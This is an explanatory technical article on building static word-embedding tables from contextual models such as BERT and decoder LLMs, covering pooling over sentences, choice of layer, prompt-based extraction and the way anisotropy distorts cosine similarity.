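# Distilling static word embeddings from contextual language models

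## Word types, word occurrences and two kinds of vector

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a language-processing program. Such a list is also called a vector. Programs compare words by comparing their vectors, so words with related meanings should have similar vectors.

A static embedding is a table with one vector for each word type, meaning each distinct word, and a program looks up the vector it needs. A contextual language model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word in a sentence. The English word "suit", for example, can mean a lawsuit or a set of clothes, and as a verb it can mean to be convenient. A static table has one vector for all three meanings, while a contextual model produces different vectors for "suit" in "she wore a grey suit" and "the tenants filed a suit".

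Distilling a static embedding from a contextual model means taking a model that computes a vector for each word occurrence and extracting a table with one vector per word type. Researchers did most of the founding work between 2019 and 2021, using BERT and similar models.

### One row per word: word2vec and GloVe

The older static tables rest on the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 idea that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. A reader who has never seen the word "blazer" can guess much of its meaning from "he buttoned his blazer". The text alone holds enough evidence to place the word near "jacket".

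In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) turned this into a prediction task for a very small neural network, known as word2vec. It has two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words, four on each side in the best setting they found, and predicts the word in the middle. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle one.

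Skip-gram gives each word w two vectors, an input vector in(w) and an output vector out(w). The probability of finding word c near word w is

p(c | w) = exp(in(w) · out(c)) / Σ exp(in(w) · out(k))

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 to 10 million words that sum is too expensive to compute at each step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore replaced it with a shortcut, negative sampling. For each true neighbour c the program draws a handful of random words n, and training maximises

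log σ(in(w) · out(c)) + Σ log σ(−in(w) · out(n))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pulls in(w) towards the words that really occur nearby; the second pushes it away from random ones. After training, the input vectors are the table.

"Suit" and "jacket" both appear near "wore" and "wool", so training pulls their input vectors towards the same output vectors and therefore towards each other. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes this convergence as the source of the meaning in the table. But "suit" also appears near "filed" and "court", and each of those occurrences changes the same row.

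GloVe starts from counts instead. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first go through a whole corpus and record X(w, c), the number of times c occurs near w. Their motivating example compares "ice" with "steam". In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it is 0.96. Ratios of this sort carry meaning, and the difference between two word vectors can express a ratio if dot products match the logarithms of counts. So training looks for vectors, and one constant b per word, such that

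in(w) · out(c) + b(w) + b′(c) ≈ log X(w, c)

and minimises the squared error over all pairs that occur at least once. A weight of (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100, and of 1 for anything higher, keeps rare and noisy pairs from mattering too much. Here the merging of meanings happens before training even begins: X("suit", c) has already added the courtroom to the wardrobe.

The result shows in the words closest to "suit" in GloVe. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) list seven in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*: suits, lawsuit, filed, lawsuits, sued, complaint, jacket. Five are legal terms and one is clothing, presumably because the training text mentions lawsuits more often than tailoring.

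Giving a word a separate row for each part of speech distinguishes only some of its meanings. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained skip-gram on text in which every word carries a part-of-speech tag, so the verb "run" and the noun "run" get separate rows. Tagging would also separate the verb "suit" from the noun, but the lawsuit and garment senses would still share a row because both are nouns.

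### How a transformer rewrites a word's vector

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all later language models. A transformer also begins with a table, but its rows belong to subwords, usually called tokens, which are the pieces into which the model's tokenizer cuts text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word such as "suit" is a single token, while "infrequent", in an example from Zhao and colleagues, is split into four: in, fr, e and quent. A word with several tokens has several vectors, and the simplest way to combine them into one is to take their mean.

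A token's input embedding is the row that the model looks up for it. This row is fixed, and it mixes a word's senses as much as a GloVe row does. The nearest neighbours of "suit" among BERT's input embeddings are "suits", "suited", "lawsuit", the piece "suit" as it occurs inside longer words, "lawsuits", "slacks" and, oddly, "47th". *Aligned at the Start* (2024) distinguishes input embeddings from word2vec and GloVe vectors by their origin and use. A language model learns its input embeddings along with its other parameters, as input for the layers above, whereas word2vec and GloVe vectors are trained separately and can be used directly.

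BERT then adds a vector for the token's position in the text and another that marks which of two sentences it belongs to, and passes the sum through a stack of layers. The base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Each layer begins with an attention step, which gives every position a set of weights over the positions in the text and mixes in information from those with high weights. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The resulting vector is called a hidden state, and the hidden state at "suit" is the contextual vector of that occurrence at that layer. In "the tenants filed a suit", information from "filed" can flow into the vector at "suit", a little more with each layer. Counting the input, one occurrence has 13 vectors in BERT-base, so anyone who distils a table from the model has to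 choose among them.

A contextual model gives a word different vectors in different sentences even when its meaning stays the same, so ambiguity explains only part of the variation between occurrences. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the sentences "A panda dog runs" and "A dog is trying to get bacon off its back". Word2vec uses the same vector for "dog" in both, while a contextual model computes two different ones, although the word refers to the same kind of animal.

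How much a contextual vector can hold also depends on whether the model uses context from one side or both. In BERT, every position can draw on words to its left and right. Such a model can't learn by predicting the next word, because that word is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained BERT to predict the originals.

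GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and the Llama models (Meta, from 2023) learn by predicting the next token, and each position can draw only on itself and the text to its left. In "The suit fits him well" and "The suit alleges fraud", such a model gives "suit" the same vector at every layer, because the text up to that point is identical. BERT also uses the text to the right, so its vectors for "suit" can distinguish the two senses. In "her lawyer filed the suit", the words that indicate the sense come first, so a left-to-right model can use them too. Left-to-right models, also known as decoders, now dominate the field, and results from BERT do not automatically carry over to them.

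### Scoring vectors against human judgement

The standard measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1.

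A similarity test is a list of word pairs with human ratings. To score a table, one computes the cosine for each pair and asks whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the people did. Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two orderings. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, and without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here are five verb pairs with their real ratings from Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016), in *SimVerb-3500*, next to invented cosines.

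| Pair | Human rating | Human rank | Cosine (invented) | Cosine rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply / respond | 9.79 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| snooze / nap | 8.80 | 2 | 0.61 | 4 | 4 |
| cook / bake | 7.80 | 3 | 0.66 | 3 | 0 |
| snore / snooze | 4.15 | 4 | 0.55 | 5 | 1 |
| stay / leave | 0.17 | 5 | 0.70 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from "stay" and "leave". The raters had instructions to score opposites like these low, but opposites occur in much the same surroundings, so a table built on surroundings tends to put them close together. If that pair dropped to the bottom of the cosine order, ρ would rise to 0.90. Because ρ depends only on order, a table in which every cosine is above 0.9 can still score perfectly.

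The tests measure different things, and the most important distinction is between similarity and relatedness. A car and a bike are similar because they are the same kind of thing. A car and petrol go together, so they are related but not similar. Analogy tests instead use questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", which a program answers by arithmetic on the vectors. The score is the share of correct answers.

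| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| RG-65 | 65 noun pairs, rated for similarity |
| WordSim-353 | 353 pairs, with ratings that mostly reflect relatedness |
| SimLex-999 | 666 noun, 222 verb and 111 adjective pairs, rated strictly for similarity |
| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 pairs made from 827 verbs, rated strictly for similarity |
| MEN | 3,000 pairs, mostly of concrete words, rated for relatedness |
| Rare Words | 2,034 pairs with infrequent words, mostly nouns |
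| Google analogies | 8,869 semantic questions (5 relations, such as capitals and currencies) and 10,675 syntactic ones (9 relations, such as plurals) |
| MSR analogies | Questions about word forms only |
| BATS | 99,200 analogy questions from 40 relations with 50 word pairs each |

The name WordSim-353 is misleading because the dataset mixes similarity with relatedness. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) point out in *SimLex-999* that its instructions did not distinguish the two, so "coffee" and "cup" got a higher rating than "car" and "train". They built SimLex-999 to separate them and told their 500 raters explicitly that related things need not be similar. MEN, described by Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014) in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics*, measures relatedness. A pair's score is the number of times, out of 50 comparisons, that raters judged it more related than another pair. The Rare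 Words set comes from Luong, Socher and Manning (2013), in *Better Word Representations with Recursive Neural Networks for Morphology*.

A similarity score means little without the name of the test, because one table can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Xue and colleagues trained a plain skip-gram table on Wikipedia text from 2025, with 100 dimensions and a window of five words on each side. It scores 0.74 on MEN and 0.23 on SimVerb-3500. Narrowing the window to one word raises the SimVerb score to 0.27 and slightly lowers the MEN score.

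Human agreement sets a rough ceiling on a table's score. On WordSim-353, the correlation between two raters averages 0.61, and between one rater and the average of the others 0.76. A table that scores 0.71 is above the first figure but below the second, which is the fairer comparison because the table is also scored against an average. The raters saw no sentences, but Hill and colleagues note that the other word in a pair can serve as context. Someone who sees "suit" next to "jacket" thinks of clothes. A static table has only one row for an ambiguous word like "suit", so it uses the same vector whether the other word is "jacket" or "complaint".

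In the Google analogy set, two relations, both about capitals, make up 57 percent of the semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) presents BATS, a balanced alternative with ten relations in each of four groups: inflection (student, students), word formation (life, lifeless), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and facts about the world. BATS also accepts all the right answers when there are several, whereas the Google set counts even a synonym of the expected word as a mistake.

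### Why reduce a contextual model to a table

The plainest reason to use a static table is that looking up a row takes almost no computation, while BERT has to run a whole sentence through 12 or 24 layers. Static tables remain in use where programs must be small and fast. They save computation more than memory, since a distilled table is small only if its vocabulary is small. The part-of-speech table of Xue and colleagues has 2.06 million rows of 300 numbers and takes up 2,468 megabytes. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, which take up about 440 megabytes at the same four bytes per number.

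Similarity tests, analogy tests and lists of nearest neighbours require one vector per word, which a contextual model does not supply. In the Stanford lecture *Distributed word representations*, Potts presents reduction to a single vector as a solution, either by feeding the model the word by itself or by averaging the word's vectors over many sentences. With the resulting table of vectors, a researcher can run the same tests on BERT as on GloVe.

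The third reason is more theoretical. BERT might outperform older methods because it has learned more about words in general, or because it uses the sentence around each word, and its results on ordinary language tasks combine the two effects. Zhao and colleagues use the reduction to separate them. A table distilled from BERT, like GloVe, gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so if the distilled table outperforms GloVe, the advantage comes from what its vectors encode about word types. The difference between BERT's performance and that of its distilled table is a first estimate of how much using the sentence adds.

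## Averaging a model's hidden states into one vector per word

The most direct way to turn a contextual model into a table is to run it on many sentences that contain a word and average the results. To build a row for "infrequent" from BERT, one collects sentences with that word, runs BERT on each, and takes a chosen layer's hidden states at the word's four tokens. One then merges the four vectors into a contextual vector for each sentence, and merges those across all the sentences into the row, which is called a pooled vector. This requires no training, but the quality of the table depends on the choice of sentences, the layer and the method used for each merging step.

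### Merging subwords, then merging sentences

In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) describe the procedure with two functions, f and g. f merges the vectors of a word's subwords within one sentence, and g merges the word's vectors from different sentences. For f they tried the smallest value in each coordinate (min), the largest (max), the mean, and the vector of the last subword (last). For g they tried min, max and mean. If a word has two subwords with the vectors (2, −1) and (0, 3), min gives (0, −1), max gives (2, 3), the mean is (1, 1) and last gives (0, 3).

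They ran these combinations on sentences from English Wikipedia, for the 2,005 words that occur in RG-65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, and scored every layer separately. The mean was the best choice for both f and g. That held for BERT and for the other models they tested, all from 2019: GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT. With a mean at both steps, the pooled vector of a word w is

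v(w) = (1/n) Σ (1/k) Σ h(j, s)

where the outer sum runs over n sentences s, the inner one over the word's k subwords j, and h(j, s) is the hidden state of subword j in sentence s at the chosen layer. A likely reason why min and max do worse is that each of their coordinates depends on a single sentence and becomes more extreme as sentences are added. In a mean, the peculiarities of individual sentences largely cancel out.

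Feeding the model a word by itself takes less compute than pooling and gives an isolated-word vector. In BERT, these vectors scored far below the pooled ones on all four tests. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a lone word is an unnatural input, one that probably never appeared in BERT's training.

Later work also finds that pooling a word's vectors over several sentences works better than encoding the word alone, but often by a smaller margin. Ferret (2022), in *Building Static Embeddings from Contextual Ones*, made vectors for 10,305 nouns and found each noun's nearest neighbour by cosine. With BERT vectors pooled over ten sentences, 21.8 percent of the nouns had a synonym as their nearest neighbour, compared with 19.2 percent with isolated-word vectors. The isolated-word vectors did best at layer 0, before BERT's layers have processed the unusual input of a word without a sentence.

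*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used the first principal component instead of the mean. This is the single direction that accounts for as much as possible of a matrix whose rows are the word's contextual vectors, one per occurrence. For the two vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), that direction is (1, 0), and their mean, (3, 0), points the same way. The two methods agree like this whenever a word's vectors share a strong common direction and their mean is not subtracted first. Since cosine similarity ignores length, they then give practically the same table. Ferret compared them on CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT that builds each word from its characters and so has no subwords to merge. With either method, 22.0 percent of the nouns had a synonym as their nearest neighbour.

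Ethayarajh's word vectors were better when they came from low layers. On SimLex-999, BERT's first layer scored 0.315 and its last scored 0.233. GPT-2 scored lower throughout, with 0.174 at its first layer and 0.140 at its last.

### Why later layers need more sentences

Bommasani and colleagues also varied the number of sentences. Their figures are totals for all 2,005 words, so 10,000 sentences means about 5 per word on average, and 1 million means about 500. The table gives the best layer's score, with the layer number in brackets.

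| Sentences in total (average per word) | BERT-base, WordSim-353 | BERT-base, SimLex-999 | BERT-base, SimVerb-3500 | BERT-large, SimLex-999 | BERT-large, SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (5) | 0.683 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) | – | – |
| 100,000 (50) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| 500,000 (250) | 0.704 (1) | 0.512 (3) | 0.385 (4) | 0.512 (6) | 0.415 (10) |
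| 1,000,000 (500) | 0.705 (1) | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) | 0.524 (15) | 0.428 (10) |

As the number of sentences increases, scores rise and the best layer tends to be a later one. This shift is clearest in the 24-layer version of XLNet, whose best layer on SimLex-999 is 0 with 10,000 sentences, then 5, 6 and 8 as the number increases, and 9 with a million.

The arithmetic of averages accounts for much of this. Imagine the vector a word would get from an unlimited supply of sentences, its true mean. Each occurrence lies some distance from that mean because of the particular sentence around it, and the average of the squared distances is the within-word variance. A mean of n randomly chosen occurrences misses the true mean by an average squared distance of

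within-word variance / n

Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors differ more from sentence to sentence in later layers. Averaging over a few sentences therefore gives a noisier vector in a late layer than in an early one, and adding sentences reduces the noise more. This explains why late layers do worse with few sentences. For a late layer to do better than an early one with many sentences, the averages it would give without noise must also fit human judgements better.

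An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the between-word variance (the spread of different words' true means) is 1 in both an early and a late layer, while the within-word variance is 1 in the early layer and 10 in the late one. With unlimited sentences, the early layer would score 0.50 and the late layer 0.55. As a rough rule, suppose the actual score is this limit multiplied by 1 / (1 + within-word variance / n), where n is the number of sentences averaged per word. This factor is the share of the spread among pooled vectors that reflects real differences between words.

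| Sentences per word | Early layer: share | Early layer: score | Late layer: share | Late layer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The early layer has almost reached its limit at 50 sentences. The late layer is still behind at that point but overtakes it somewhere before 500 sentences.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed this variance explanation but were unsure whether it was complete. They suggested that averaging may also counteract anisotropy, the tendency of all vectors in a layer to point in similar directions. The exact layer numbers also call for some caution, because the layers were picked after the fact for scoring best on each test, and neighbouring layers can have similar scores.

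### Combining layers, and how many sentences are enough

A word's vector can also be averaged over several layers. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) did this in some of the 24 configurations it compared in English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. The configurations differed in the model (a BERT for one language or a BERT for 104), the input (the word alone or in sentences), the treatment of BERT's special tokens and the choice of layers. The five tasks were word similarity, the BATS analogies, finding a word's translation, searching documents in another language, and classifying the relation between two words, for instance as synonyms or opposites.

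A BERT model trained on one language works better than the multilingual one, often by a wide margin. In the translation task, a model scores 1 if it always ranks the right translation first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. For English and Finnish, with ten sentences per word and an average over the layers up to the eighth, the single-language models scored 0.499 and the multilingual model scored 0.251.

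The other easy choice is to leave out the markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of its input. They have hidden states like any other token, so a program may include them in the average by mistake. For isolated words in English and German, with hidden states averaged over all layers, including the markers lowers the translation score from 0.446 to 0.313.

The choice of layers is harder because it depends on the task. When Vulić and colleagues tested layers one at a time, the best was always among the first five. Averaging from layer 0 upwards did better than any single layer, though the gain varied widely. In English–German translation, the best single layer scored 0.400 and the average of all layers scored 0.542. On English word similarity, averaging raised the score only from 0.513 to 0.518, and including layers above the fourth lowered it. High layers alone are a poor choice.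 With isolated words, an average of layers 0 to 6 scored 0.432 on translation between English, German and Finnish, while an average of layers 6 to 12 scored 0.230.

Vulić and colleagues also compared 10 sentences per word with 100 and found only a marginal difference. For English–German translation, with layers up to the eighth, the score rose from 0.527 to 0.532. The average over all ten language pairs rose from 0.404 to 0.406, compared with 0.398 for words encoded in isolation.

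The rising scores that Bommasani and colleagues found need not contradict this, because their average of 5 sentences per word was very unevenly distributed. They sampled sentences at random, so common words got most of them and a rare word could get none, in which case they used its isolated-word vector. Part of the rise between 10,000 and 100,000 sentences therefore probably comes from words that got their first real sentences. Beyond 100,000 sentences, BERT-base gains only 0.003 on WordSim-353 and 0.013 on SimLex-999, but 0.045 on SimVerb-3500, which tests verbs.

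How much it helps to average over more sentences also depends on the layer. Vulić and colleagues included the lowest layers, whose vectors vary little between sentences. In the invented example, going from 10 to 100 sentences raises the share of real differences from 0.91 to 0.99 in the early layer and from 0.50 to 0.91 in the late one.

The size of the corpus may be another reason. Vulić and colleagues needed vectors for 100,000 words per language, but took their English sentences from a million lines of European Parliament proceedings. Many of those words probably occur there fewer than ten times, so the two settings give them the same vector.

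Ferret had up to 250 sentences per noun from a corpus of news articles. In the fourth layer of CharacterBERT, using all of them instead of ten raised the share of nouns whose nearest neighbour was a synonym from 22.0 to 22.5 percent. So about ten sentences seem to be enough for low layers, and more sentences help mainly with later layers and verbs.

### Choosing informative sentences

Computing vectors for 100,000 words takes 50 million runs of the model with 500 sentences per word, and still takes a million with ten. Wang, Bouraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Sentence Selection Strategies for Distilling Word Embeddings from BERT*, asked whether a few well-chosen sentences could replace many random ones. Random sentences are often poor evidence of what a word means. Their Wikipedia sample for "banana" included a remark about banana plugs (electrical connectors) and a line from a song about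 having a banana with Lady Diana.

They tried several ways of finding better ones. One was to take the first sentences that mention the word in its own Wikipedia article, and another was to add a dictionary definition. A third used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words share a sentence than chance would predict:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that a sentence contains both words, and p(w) and p(c) are the probabilities that it contains each of them. The method finds the n words with the highest values for w and picks one sentence for each. For "banana", it found sentences about plantains and about cooking bananas in the Philippines. Looking for sentences that begin with the plural ("Bananas must be transported...") or that list many things worked less well.

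Wang and colleagues evaluated vectors with simple classifiers rather than similarity tests. They trained the classifiers to predict properties of words from their vectors, such as everyday facts about objects or the broad category of a noun, and reported F1, a score up to 100 that penalises both missed and false positives. They also compared ordinary contextual vectors with masked ones, made by replacing the word with BERT's mask token so that the vector came entirely from the surrounding words.

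With masked vectors, choosing the sentences helps most when only one is used. On a set of everyday properties, a single random sentence gives an F1 of 44.8, while a definition gives 56.9. With five sentences, random ones score 57.0, and a definition plus sentences from the word's own article scores 59.9. With twenty, the scores are 61.5 and 64.1. Using 500 random sentences gives 60.8, slightly less than twenty random ones, so beating that score is weaker evidence for choosing sentences than it may seem.

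Ordinary vectors depend much less on which sentences are selected. When averaging over all layers with five sentences, random sentences scored higher than selected ones on the same properties, 62.7 against 60.3. This makes sense because the model's input includes the word itself, so the vector doesn't have to be inferred from the surrounding words alone.

The larger sample did keep an advantage in a harder task, completing the rules of a structured knowledge base. On the knowledge base about wine, twenty random sentences scored 16.6, twenty selected ones 20.1 and 500 random ones 23.0. Wang and colleagues started from a misreading of Bommasani and colleagues, whom they cite as showing that 500 sentences per word are much better than 10 or 100. They apparently mistook total sentence counts in thousands for counts per word.

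Ferret selected sentences by their vectors instead of their text, but this made no real difference. One selection used the ten occurrences closest to a word's mean, which should mostly share its dominant meaning. The other two used the ten farthest away and an even spread, which could cover the rarer meanings. In Ferret's best method, the nearest neighbour was a synonym for 22.9 percent of the nouns with each of the three selections and for 22.8 percent with random occurrences.

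That method changes the merging step by borrowing from retrofitting, a family of techniques that adjust finished word vectors so that known synonyms move closer together. Ferret treated a word's occurrences and their mean as synonyms of one another, adjusted them all, and used the adjusted mean as the row. With random occurrences, this raised the share of nouns with a synonym as nearest neighbour from 22.0 to 22.8 percent in CharacterBERT, and a variant raised the share from 21.8 to 22.5 percent in BERT.

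The gain depends on the retrofitting technique. Ferret used PARAGRAM, whose training objective pulls related vectors together and pushes unrelated ones apart. An older technique that only pulls vectors together left the score at 22.0. Pulling points towards their own mean barely moves the mean, so the gain probably comes from pushing unrelated vectors apart.

### A prompt in place of sentences

A short phrase might be a compromise between a lone word, which is a strange input, and fifty sentences, which take a lot of compute. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tried this with seven text-embedding models. These models turn a whole text into one vector, typically for search, so there is no need to locate the word in the text or merge vectors. Ranjan compared eight ways of writing the input. The table shows five of them, with scores on SimLex-999.

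| Model | Word alone | Spaces on both sides | "word:" | "meaning:" | "Represent the semantic concept:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.391 | 0.426 | 0.457 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.474 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.547 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| embed-english-v3.0 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
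| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.619 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.510 |

Every model improves when the input is "meaning: dog" instead of "dog". Voyage-3, a commercial model from Voyage AI, improves the most. Its vectors for bare words are useless for this test, but with the longest prompt they reach 0.587. Just adding a space on each side of the word raises the score to 0.391, so the input format, rather than word meaning, accounts for much of the initial failure.

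These models were built for sentences and longer texts, and that alone may make them handle single words badly. It is unclear how far the result carries over to BERT or to a general language model. No prompt was best for all seven models, and some prompts lowered scores. The longest prompt reduced the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 on SimLex-999 and that of embed-english-v3.0 on WordSim-353, the latter from 0.715 to 0.649. Ranjan's main reported gains use the best prompt for each model on each test, selected on the test itself, so they are somewhat optimistic. Ranjan also does not compare prompting with averaging over sentences in the same models.

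*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) did make such a comparison in general language models. It covered five encoders, which use context on both sides as BERT does, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. For each of nearly 10,000 words, Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted one vector from the word in isolation, one from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" and one averaged over 50 sentences from web text. They chose 50 because pilot runs showed little benefit from more. They then fed each kind of vector to a linear model to predict 58 properties of words, including how concrete a word is, how pleasant it is and at what age people learn it.

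The score was R², the share of the variation in a property that the prediction explains, minus the R² from the same procedure with shuffled ratings. Compared with isolated words, either form of context raised the score by a median of 0.112, and the score rose for all 58 properties. Averaging over sentences was consistently better than using the question prompt. The question prompt therefore provides part of the benefit of real sentences with one fiftieth as many runs.

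### Decoder models

A left-to-right model cannot use the text after a word, so fifty sentences that begin with "Suits" would all produce the same vector for that word. Averaging over ordinary sentences still works, but each sentence provides less evidence about the word than it would in BERT.

Recent studies mostly accept this and keep the 2020 method with small changes. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) applied it to 5,000 nouns in eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged over subwords and over 50 sentences, skipped layer 0 because it contains no context, and subtracted the average vector of all 5,000 words from each word's vector to reduce the effect of anisotropy. They also extracted vectors from single prompts, including the "What is the meaning of the word" question. Nearly all of that question's text comes before the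 word, which suits decoders because they use only earlier text as context.

The mean over subwords is less clearly the right choice in a decoder, where each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The hidden state for "in", the first piece of "infrequent", is computed without the rest of the word, and only the last piece's state takes in all of it. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) therefore describes using the last subword's hidden state for Llama-3.1-8B. Bommasani and colleagues had found that the mean worked better than the last subword even in GPT-2, which has the same limitation, though GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

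Other methods give the word access to the text on its right. Developers have used them mainly to embed whole texts, but they would work for single words too:

- Echo prompting, which *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) describes, puts the text into the input twice and uses the hidden states of the second copy. In "the suit alleges fraud, the suit alleges fraud", the second "suit" comes after the first "fraud". The price is an input of twice the length.
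- One can also remove the restriction and let every position attend to both sides. Because the model did not learn to work this way, a method called LLM2Vec follows the change with a short round of training, according to *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examines word vectors from decoders changed in this manner, as means over subwords in the final layer.
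- A third route is a model that uses both sides from the start. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model of the same size and depth whose vectors draw on the following text as well.

The choice of layer is also different for decoders than for BERT. A decoder's last layer prepares the prediction of the next token, so its state at "suit" encodes more about what may come next than about "suit" itself. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the final layer was never the best for any property in any of their ten models. The best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in fewer than 1 percent of cases for decoders, compared with about 7 percent for encoders.

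There is less agreement on which of the remaining layers to use. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* uses layer 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites 2024 work on Llama-2, also with 32 layers, which found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token's identity is hardest to recover in the middle layers, where performance on semantic tests stagnates or drops.

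These recommendations come from different tasks. The Llama-2 result comes from a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which requires keeping the word's uses apart, while a static table merges them. Tikhomirova and Wulff's measurements are more relevant to building a table, and they suggest that the choice of layer is less critical. Scores for isolated-word vectors had pronounced peaks at particular depths, but vectors with context kept 80 to 90 percent of their best score through large parts of the network.

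## How a few large coordinates distort similarity between vectors

Most of the scores so far use cosine similarity, and they drop in the late layers of BERT and GPT-2. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because a few coordinates of a hidden state can be so much larger than the rest that they determine nearly the whole cosine.

The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000, and each has a length of √10,001, so their cosine is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Subtracting the shared 100 leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

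### Random words with a cosine near 1

The anisotropy of a layer is the expected cosine between two randomly chosen occurrences x and y:

A = E[cos(h(x), h(y))]

where h(x) is the hidden state of x at that layer. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, A would be 0. Ethayarajh found that it is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and then climbs steeply, until two random words in the last layer have a cosine near 1. BERT's vectors also tend to become more alike in higher layers, though its next-to-last layer is more anisotropic than its last.

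A cosine is hard to interpret without the average cosine between random words in the same layer, which Ethayarajh uses as a baseline. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are very similar if the baseline is 0.1, but less similar than the average random pair if it is 0.99.

A high baseline alone need not spoil a similarity test, which scores only the order of the pairs. Suppose every vector has the same large value c in one coordinate, and let u and v be the remaining coordinates of two vectors. Their cosine is then approximately

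1 − ‖u − v‖² / (2c²)

All the cosines are just below 1, but the pairs still rank by the distance between u and v. This ranking becomes unreliable when the large coordinate varies. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0) have the same last two coordinates, yet their cosine is 0.996, lower than the 0.9999 of the earlier pair, whose last two coordinates had nothing in common.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

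Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. Coordinate i adds u(i) v(i) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) to the cosine between u and v, and they averaged this contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then deleted the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed every cosine and calculated r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain. A low r² means that the deleted coordinates had largely determined which pairs counted as similar. The table shows results for the most anisotropic layer of each model, with word2vec and GloVe for comparison.

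| Vectors | Mean cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from top three | r² without largest | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
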